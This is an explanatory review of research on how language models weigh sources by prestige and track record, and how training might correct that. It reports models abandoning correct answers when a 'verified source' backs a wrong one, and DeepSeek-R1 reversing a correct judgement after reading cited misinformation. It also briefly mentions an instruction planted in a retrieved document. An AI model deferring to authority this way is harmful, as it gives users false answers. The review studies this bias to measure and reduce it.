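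The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. In one test, it learned more from statements marked with a new string than from those of the reliable source. This did not happen when the researchers merged the two stages of training.

In another version, the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad source 5% of the time. The model learned the good source's false statements better than the bad source's true ones, even though training questions contradicted those false statements. This resembles a residual status effect because the source's reputation outweighed direct evidence about the claim.

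Confirmation also favours claims that agree with one another, whether or not they are true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, though smaller models did not favour it. When all the errors of a given type followed a single false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, which was no advantage. The result was much the same in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although the correct solution was favoured over one false rule that was constructed differently.

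These experiments had no named sources, but they suggest a limit to what a model can learn from whether sources confirm one another. A source's scattered mistakes will conflict with the rest of the text, but sources that all make the same mistake will confirm one another.

### From one source to a kind of source

Schuster and colleagues invented the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, so no training text could have confirmed its claims. A model that accepts those claims must be generalising from similar sources.

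In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest that models learn whom to believe by grouping authors who write alike and tend to be right. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut that share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it. Because the test questions relied on different facts from the training questions, the model had probably learned which kind of author to imitate.

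To see where such a grouping could come from, the researchers trained small models on equations attributed to invented authors. They left out one operation for certain authors, then asked the model to complete those authors' equations for that operation. When the training data had some authors who were usually right about every operation and others who were usually wrong, the model gave mostly correct results for the author who had usually been right about the other operations. When each of the main authors was right about a different mix of operations, the model gave wrong results even for the most truthful author.

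A model could learn a diffuse status characteristic in the same way. If the text shows people with doctorates being right about many subjects, the model may predict that they are also right about subjects where the text has no record of them. The text supports this prediction less if it shows them being right only in their own fields. The arithmetic data makes the pattern easier to learn than ordinary text would, because each equation began with its author's label.

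### Training with web addresses

Much pretraining text is not labelled with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and omitted it for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained normally. Normal training needed 50% more data to reach the same score.

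When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the benefit did not depend on the names. The model seems to have gained from knowing which documents belonged together. In principle, it could learn from such strings which sources are reliable without learning anything about their prestige.

With real addresses, however, the names affected the model's answers after training. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia website, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. An invented address containing the words "fact quiz master" also improved its score by about 6 points. That site had no track record, so the model must have relied on the words in its name, as it may have done with the invented registry. A quiz-like address might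 also prompt quiz-like answers. These tests did not include conflicting claims.

Labels other than web addresses have helped less. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (pieces of text) to match one trained normally on 100 billion, while scores for a document's quality made no noticeable difference. Topic labels did not help in that study either, although Gao and colleagues got nearly the full benefit from short topic descriptions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels can make a model worse at working out hidden context from a short prompt. A model trained on labelled sources might therefore be worse at judging an unlabelled one.

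### Familiarity

If many writers copy a newspaper's claim, a model's training text repeats the claim more often and appears to confirm it. Both the repetition and the apparent confirmation push the model toward accepting the claim. Unless the articles mention where they got it, the model can't distinguish a claim that ten journalists checked from one that a single journalist checked.

The frequency of a claim in training text has a strong effect on its own. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's training text followed a false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions did. Repeating a claim within a prompt also overturned the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, but in that case the model was choosing between claims in the prompt rather than learning them in training.

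Real news outlets differ in both fame and accuracy. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of identical articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether the source was credible. The answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, had a rank correlation of .88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Confirmation would produce this correlation, but the model could also have learned the ranking from text that praises the *New York Times* or mocks the *National Enquirer*. The model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, contrary to the professional ratings. Familiarity might explain that, though a single pair is weak evidence.

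A high correlation is also easy to get with only eight outlets, most of them either very reputable or notorious. Across 132 news sites, Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no link between a site's reliability and how much it shifted a model's answer, so a model may have learned an outlet's reputation without using it.

Scientific papers offer another way to study familiarity, because a paper cited by a thousand others appears in at least a thousand documents. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found that models asked to produce reference lists strongly favour highly cited papers and prestigious venues. The review describes gender and country biases as weaker than in human citations, or even slightly corrected. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which ChatGPT favoured highly cited, older papers from renowned journals. Sociologists call such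 self-reinforcing advantage the Matthew effect.

A model will tend to recall the papers that appeared most often in its training text, without necessarily giving their claims more weight. Highly cited papers may also be more useful. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* that citations can also concentrate on a few papers when the model has no sign of their status. They gave 11 models the real titles and abstracts of 30 papers at a time, drawn at random from a set of 120, and allowed at most ten citations. They hid the venues and citation counts, replaced the authors' names and reassigned the years.

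The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations. If the choices had been random, the most-cited tenth would have received 15.6% (more than a tenth, because some papers are always chosen more often by chance). Eight human experts did 53 of the 120 tasks, and their choices were about as spread out as random ones. But one expert did 41 of the 53, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

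Models from three companies agreed with one another almost as much as models from the same company did. Overlapping training text or similar post-training could explain this. The models may have recognised papers they had often seen cited, or they may all favour a certain kind of abstract. In either case, the bias towards famous papers in ordinary use can't come entirely from visible signs of prestige, such as venues and citation counts. Part of it does, since swapping these changed the recommendations in the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues.

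### Imitation and the human parallel

No published experiment has isolated the effect of imitation. Suppose that in written accounts of meetings, the group adopts the professor's answer in 80% of disagreements with a student, but the professor is right in only 60%. A model that predicts this text well will give a probability of .80 to the group siding with the professor and .60 to the professor being right. Imitation distorts the model's own judgement only if the model answers a factual question using the probability that the group sides with the professor instead of the probability that the professor is right.

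People seem to confuse influence with ability in a similar way. Status construction theory, which Ridgeway proposed in 1991, explains how a trait can become a status characteristic even if the people who have it are no more capable and no better off than anyone else. In a group with a shared task, small accidents can create a hierarchy. Someone makes an early suggestion, and the others accept it, expect more of that person, and give them more chances to contribute. If people with the same visible trait repeatedly gain influence, group members may conclude that the trait signals ability. They carry this belief into new groups and teach it to others by treating people accordingly.

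A model trained on accounts of thousands of such groups would meet the same coincidence between trait and influence, and could draw the same mistaken conclusion. But there are several differences:

- Text often includes the outcome. Members of a discussion group may never learn who was right, whereas a corpus contains answer keys, retractions and later measurements.
- Pretraining has nothing like the social pressure that makes people defer despite their doubts.
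- People keep revising and spreading their beliefs as they meet others. Pretraining ends, and a model can then pass a ranking on only through its answers, some of which may end up in the training text of later models.
- Writers don't record encounters evenly. A student who proves a professor wrong makes a better story than one who gives way, so text may understate how often people defer.

### Which changes to the text would matter

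The three explanations predict different results if developers change the training text. The predictions below assume that nothing else changes and that only one explanation is true.

| Change to the text | Confirmation | Imitation | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote eminent and obscure sources equally often | Little change | Little change | Flatter ranking |
| Add corrections of eminent sources' errors | Flatter, or reversed if the errors are common enough | Little change unless people in the text stop deferring | Slightly stronger, since each correction names the source again |
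| Label sources with their track records | Ranking shifts towards accurate sources | Little change | Little change |
| Add scenes in which people follow whoever has the better record | Little change | Ranking shifts towards people with good records | Little change |

The experiment with invented newspapers comes closest to testing balanced attribution. It kept the number of mentions equal and varied the support, and the preference was for newspapers with more support. Giving one newspaper more mentions but no more support would show whether familiarity alone has an effect.

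The best evidence on corrections comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who varied how often the two sources were right. When each was right half the time, the model no longer distinguished between them. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model still believed the more reliable source even when that source was wrong. A few corrections would therefore probably do little to reduce a model's trust in a source that is usually right. Their effect on a source trusted because of its title is less clear.

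Researchers have tested the effect of a source's track record mostly in prompts. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tells the model that a source is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the source then endorses a wrong answer. A Gemma model followed the source in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. The rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model and changed little for GPT-5.4. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other models based on their past interactions.

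Nobody seems to have added sources' track records to pretraining text and then tested whose claims the model accepts. A web address identifies a source but doesn't indicate its accuracy. The quality scores that failed to speed up training rated documents rather than their authors' track records, and training speed doesn't measure whether a model trusts the right sources.

Testing for imitation requires a separate experiment. Researchers could invent two titles, give their holders equal accuracy and equally many mentions, and write dialogues in which holders of one title usually defer to holders of the other. They would then train a model on these dialogues and have it judge new conflicting claims from holders of the two titles. If the model favored claims from holders of the title that others had deferred to, examples of deference would be enough to turn an invented title into a status characteristic.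 If it treated the titles equally but could still predict who would defer in a new dialogue, it would have learned the pattern of deference without using it to judge claims.

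## How feedback, written rules and fine-tuning change the ordering

Whatever ranking of sources a model learns from pretraining text, post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. Much of post-training consists of preference training, which in its classic form has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better answer.
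3. A separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer that raters pick.
4. Developers train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs of answers that raters compared, without a reward model. With or without a reward model, the language model learns what raters prefer, which matches the truth only as far as raters can recognise it.

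### When raters can't check

Suppose a model has two documents about a concert hall. One of its answers says that the hall holds 250 people and cites a national heritage agency. The other says 280 and cites the hall's caretaker. With invented numbers, let the caretaker be right in 60% of such disagreements. Raters who check the claim pick the right answer, and raters who can't check pick the agency's answer 80% of the time. If one rater in five checks, the agency's answer wins this share of comparisons:

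.2 × .40 + .8 × .80 = .72

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score is the logarithm of its worth. The agency's answer then scores ln(.72 / .28), or .94, higher, although it is wrong more often than not. Three-quarters of the raters would have to check for this advantage to disappear.

Training can magnify the raters' preference. In the standard set-up, the language model's ideal behaviour follows this rule:

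new odds = old odds × exp(score difference / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. A model that was equally likely to write either answer before fine-tuning will cite the agency 72% of the time if β is 1, as often as the raters chose that answer, and 87% of the time if β is 0.5.

The example depends on the assumption that raters who can't check a claim prefer the more prestigious source. There is good evidence that citations can impress people even when they don't support anything, but less evidence that prestige has the same effect.

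### What raters and reward models favour

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked questions and compared answers from two models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. A one-unit increase in supporting citations, on a normalised scale, was associated with 33% higher odds of winning, compared with 31% for irrelevant citations. Voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of what the cited pages contained.

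However, answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, so more prestigious sources were not always preferred. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. All these results are correlations, so an answer that cited a blog may have won for some other reason.

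Expert raters had different preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions by 102 researchers, who could open the cited papers. Four models judged the same pairs but saw only the answers. One of them, Skywork, had been trained as a reward model. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed when the citation difference between the two answers was one standard deviation larger, controlling for length and content.

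| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No significant effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No significant effect |
| Skywork 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The models favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, although the models couldn't check whether those sources supported the answer. But the only actual reward model among them strongly penalised a high citation count, so a developer who used it would not be training models to cite many sources. None of these comparisons directly tests the concert-hall example, which would require showing raters the same claim with a prestigious source and with an obscure one.

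*Who Endorsed It?* and the other studies of authority bias described earlier found that a credential can change a model's choice. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect depends on the kind of question. In its experiments, reasoning models judged answers, and the wrong answers had authoritative references attached. The references reduced accuracy more on factual questions than on human-preference datasets, where accuracy stayed fairly stable and in one case rose by 8%, perhaps because the reference led the model to recheck the answer.

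DeepSeek-R1 initially judged a chemistry question correctly, but then accepted the cited misinformation. The paper attributes such reversals to a lack of confidence about the facts. If so, model raters will rely most on prestige for questions where their knowledge is weakest, which is also where developers are least likely to notice that the training data rewards the wrong answer.

### Before and after post-training

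Comparing a model before and after post-training would show what preference training does to an ordering. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) describes such a comparison for impressions of people. The team wrote nearly 26,000 short events, like "a professor praises a student", and collected impressions from base and fine-tuned versions of several models. They compared these impressions with the predictions of affect control theory, a sociological theory in which an impression depends on who acts, what they do and to whom.

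The models' impressions depended overwhelmingly on who acted. Post-training had no consistent effect, and the shifts it caused were hard to predict. Some models became more extreme, and others moved further from the theory's predictions. The conference abstract, *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, names three of the versions compared, all derived from LLaMA-3 by different training, and describes the main interest as gender-related impressions.

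The models' insensitivity to the other person departs from expectation states theory, in which an advantage depends on both people. A model that has the same impression of a sergeant regardless of the other person has something closer to a list of ranks. But an impression of someone is not a judgement about whether their claim is true, and the study compared the models with a theory's predictions rather than with new ratings by people. The study is better evidence that post-training has no single effect than it is about whom models believe.

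The comparison of training stages by Vijjini and colleagues can't settle the question either, because it included no model from before post-training.

Developers train models not to agree with whatever a user asserts, but *Authority Bias in Language Models* suggests that this has not made them equally sceptical of sources. In seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, a note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer overturned between 45% and 88% of correct trivia answers. When the experimenters varied the wording for the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the verified source the most. Some of that difference is reasonable, because "verified" implies that somebody checked. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers after an endorsement from either a source or a user, so training on human text doesn't inevitably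 produce this weakness.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) warns that training a model to reduce gender bias can widen gaps on other attributes, a risk known as bias spillover. A developer who trained away a preference for women's claims would therefore need to remeasure the effects of age, race and occupation.

### The right to instruct and the likelihood of being right

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document plays a crucial role in training. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic uses it to generate training data and to rank responses. The constitution can therefore guide the choice between answers in the second step of preference training, which would otherwise depend on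 a rater's taste.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec's core as a chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority. These levels determine which instruction the model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

Authority of this kind differs from credibility. Suppose a user asks for a summary in French and mentions that the concert hall holds 250 people, while a surveyor's report that the model retrieves gives 280. The user is entitled to choose the language, but that doesn't make their figure more likely to be right. The surveyor probably knows the capacity better, but a line in the report telling readers to hire the surveyor's firm gives the model no reason to recommend the firm.

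*Authority Bias in Language Models* points out that a model could refuse a document's order to abandon its instructions and still believe the document's false account of the facts. Wrong answers from sources also swayed most models more than wrong answers from users did, so models do not simply believe whoever they obey.

The rules on honesty apply more directly to conflicting claims. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the constitution's argument that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them about the world, and he lists truthfulness and calibration among the qualities this requires. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, so calibration rules out any remaining status effect.

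But calibration allows a model to use any accurate group average, including one for gender. A fairness rule could forbid that. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "uphold fairness" among the rules in an early 2025 version of the spec. When a man and a woman disagree about an engine and nothing else is known about them, fairness and accuracy may require different answers.

Even-handedness also means different things for opinions and for facts. A model can describe two views on a tax fairly without choosing between them, but giving two dates of birth equal weight is a mistake if one comes from a much more reliable record. One side of a factual conflict can also come from the user's question. In August 2026, OpenAI announced clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The guidance applies, for example, when a user asks why a hall was built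 for 250 people and the hall actually seats 280.

Such documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rules. Researchers would have to measure whether training on a rule about honesty changes how much weight a model gives to a person's job title.

### What has worked with people

Sociologists have tried to reduce status effects mainly by telling people that a status characteristic is irrelevant and by giving them evidence of competence that contradicts it. Berger and colleagues review both methods in their 1980 article.

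Stulac's statement that reading skill was unrelated to a new task is the clearest example of declared irrelevance. Rosenholtz built on it with a curriculum for fifth and sixth graders, who worked on tasks that required three new abilities and came to see these abilities as independent of one another. On a later task, the better readers dominated the poorer ones significantly less than in classes without the curriculum.

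Cohen and Roper used contrary evidence by teaching black schoolchildren to build a radio and to teach others how, then having them teach white pupils. Afterwards, mixed groups played a board game in which they had to agree on each move. Changing only the black children's expectations of themselves did not change who had influence. Changing the white children's expectations as well made the groups significantly more equal, so the evidence had to reach the people who were deferring too little. Telling the children that the radio skills mattered for the game strengthened the overall effect, but the less active black child in a group then took part less.

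Pugh and Wahrman trained men and women to believe that women were better at a task. This made the two sexes about equally influential, and the effect was still significant the next day, when each participant had a new partner. Women had equal influence only when participants believed that women were better, as we would expect if people add the new evidence to the old status cue instead of discarding the cue. Telling people that the cue is irrelevant should remove it.

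Who provides the evidence can also matter. In mostly black schools in Baltimore, Entwisle and Webster found that praise from black teachers raised pupils' expectations of themselves, while praise from white teachers had little effect. Berger and colleagues give no effect sizes for these interventions, and most took place in one setting over a short time. The interventions therefore show that status effects can change, but not by how much.

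Hiding the cue is a third option, but it can hurt the people it is meant to help. *Mixed Impressions*, a research round-up in National Affairs, summarises an experiment on how economists' opinions affect the public. Visibly senior women were more persuasive than men with the same opinions, and removing their university and professor title eliminated the difference. Readers had apparently learned more from the women's titles than from the men's. A developer who stripped titles from documents to make a model fairer could remove a woman's best evidence of expertise.

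### Changing the model

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model, but this has worked poorly. In the experiments with news outlets, telling models to avoid source bias often failed to reduce the bias or made it worse. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess credibility and ignore repetition, but this usually failed to restore the original ranking.

They had more success with distillation, a method in which one model learns to reproduce another's answers. The teacher was the original Gemma-3-4B, and the student was a copy with a small set of trainable additions. The researchers took 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private persons and made a second version of each prompt in which one table appeared twice. The student had to minimise this loss:

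loss = .2 × KL(T, S) + .8 × KL(T, S′)

T is the teacher's pair of answer probabilities for the prompt without repetition, S is the student's for the same prompt, and S′ is the student's for the prompt with the repeated table. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the teacher assigns the newspaper's claim a probability of .70 and the student assigns it .30 once the other claim is repeated, the divergence is .34, and training moves the student's probability back towards .70.

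The researchers then tested the student on new entities and on types of source absent from its training, using a prompt that mentioned credibility.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Shift from repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
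| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The first row shows a 79.2% reduction, and the third shows that the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The last row matters more for status, because the government's lead over social media users nearly tripled. The method made the ranking harder to overturn but no fairer or more accurate. That was its purpose, since it trains the model to match the teacher's .70 for the newspaper, whether or not the newspaper deserves it.

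Fine-tuning on a different target could remove a status ranking. Suppose a model gives the answer 250 a probability of .70 when a surgeon backs it and .40 when a cashier does. A developer could train the model to give it .55, the average, in both cases. This would remove the effect of the job titles but keep any preference for one number over the other. The developer would have to limit this training to topics on which surgeons have no special knowledge, or the model might also learn to ignore surgeons on surgery.

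Developers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. *Authority Bias in Language Models* compares activity on questions with and without an endorsement from a source, and treats the average difference as an "authority direction". Removing it cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The effect was smaller in three other models (from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS, for example) and negligible in Gemma 4. Scores on two general tests didn't change detectably, although the samples were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points. More importantly, the experiment did not test whether the models still accepted *correct* information from sources, and a model that ignored every source would do just as well on the trivia questions with wrong endorsements.

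It would be better to train models to weigh sources by how often they have been right. Schuster and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2024), who trained models to use information about a source's credibility when writing answers. Results described earlier suggest that this kind of training could help, since Qwen3.5-27B almost always identified the source with the better record but hardly used that record in its choices.

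One way to fine-tune a model to weigh track records over titles is to assign the two independently in the training examples and reward the model for the probability it gives to the true claim. If one source is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, the best probability for the more reliable source's claim is .73, whichever source has the title. The training set would also need examples with titles but no track records, in which titles are as informative as they are in reality. Otherwise the model might learn that titles are never informative.

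### Accuracy and an equal hearing

Removing an informative cue lowers accuracy when nothing replaces it. If physicians were right 90% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 would score about 31 points higher on medical questions by following them as readily as it did in the experiment by Mammen and colleagues. A remedy that made it ignore physicians would prevent the harm from the 10% of cases where they are wrong, but it would lose that entire gain.

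Keeping the cue also has a drawback, which an average can hide. Suppose again that professors are right 75% of the time and students 60%. This time, one in five students is an expert on the topic and is right 96% of the time, while the rest are right 51% of the time. The table shows what happens when a professor and a student disagree on a yes-or-no question.

| What the model goes by | Share of disagreements it gets right | Share of expert students' claims it accepts |
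|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% |
| The title | 67% | 0% |
| Whether the student is an expert | 76% | 100% |

Expert students are involved in only 12% of the disagreements, but they are right in 89% of those cases, so always rejecting their claims lowers accuracy by about 9 points. Ignoring titles would give their claims more weight but lower accuracy by 17 points, whereas identifying the experts would increase both.

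A student's track record may be hard to get. It exists only if somebody checks the student's claims, and people have little reason to check them if a system always sides with professors. Titles, or the lack of them, may then count most for the groups whose competence is least documented.

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, and on those subjects a marginalised person may be more credible than the official account that drowns them out. A stronger preference for government sources would drown out such people further, even if it improved answers about dates of birth.

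A model can reduce the conflict by also mentioning the claim it finds less likely. For example, it can say that the professor's answer is more likely to be right, at odds of about two to one, and add that a student who has studied the topic disagrees, so that the user can check. This helps less when the user needs a single number, and it doesn't help when the model itself acts on the answer.
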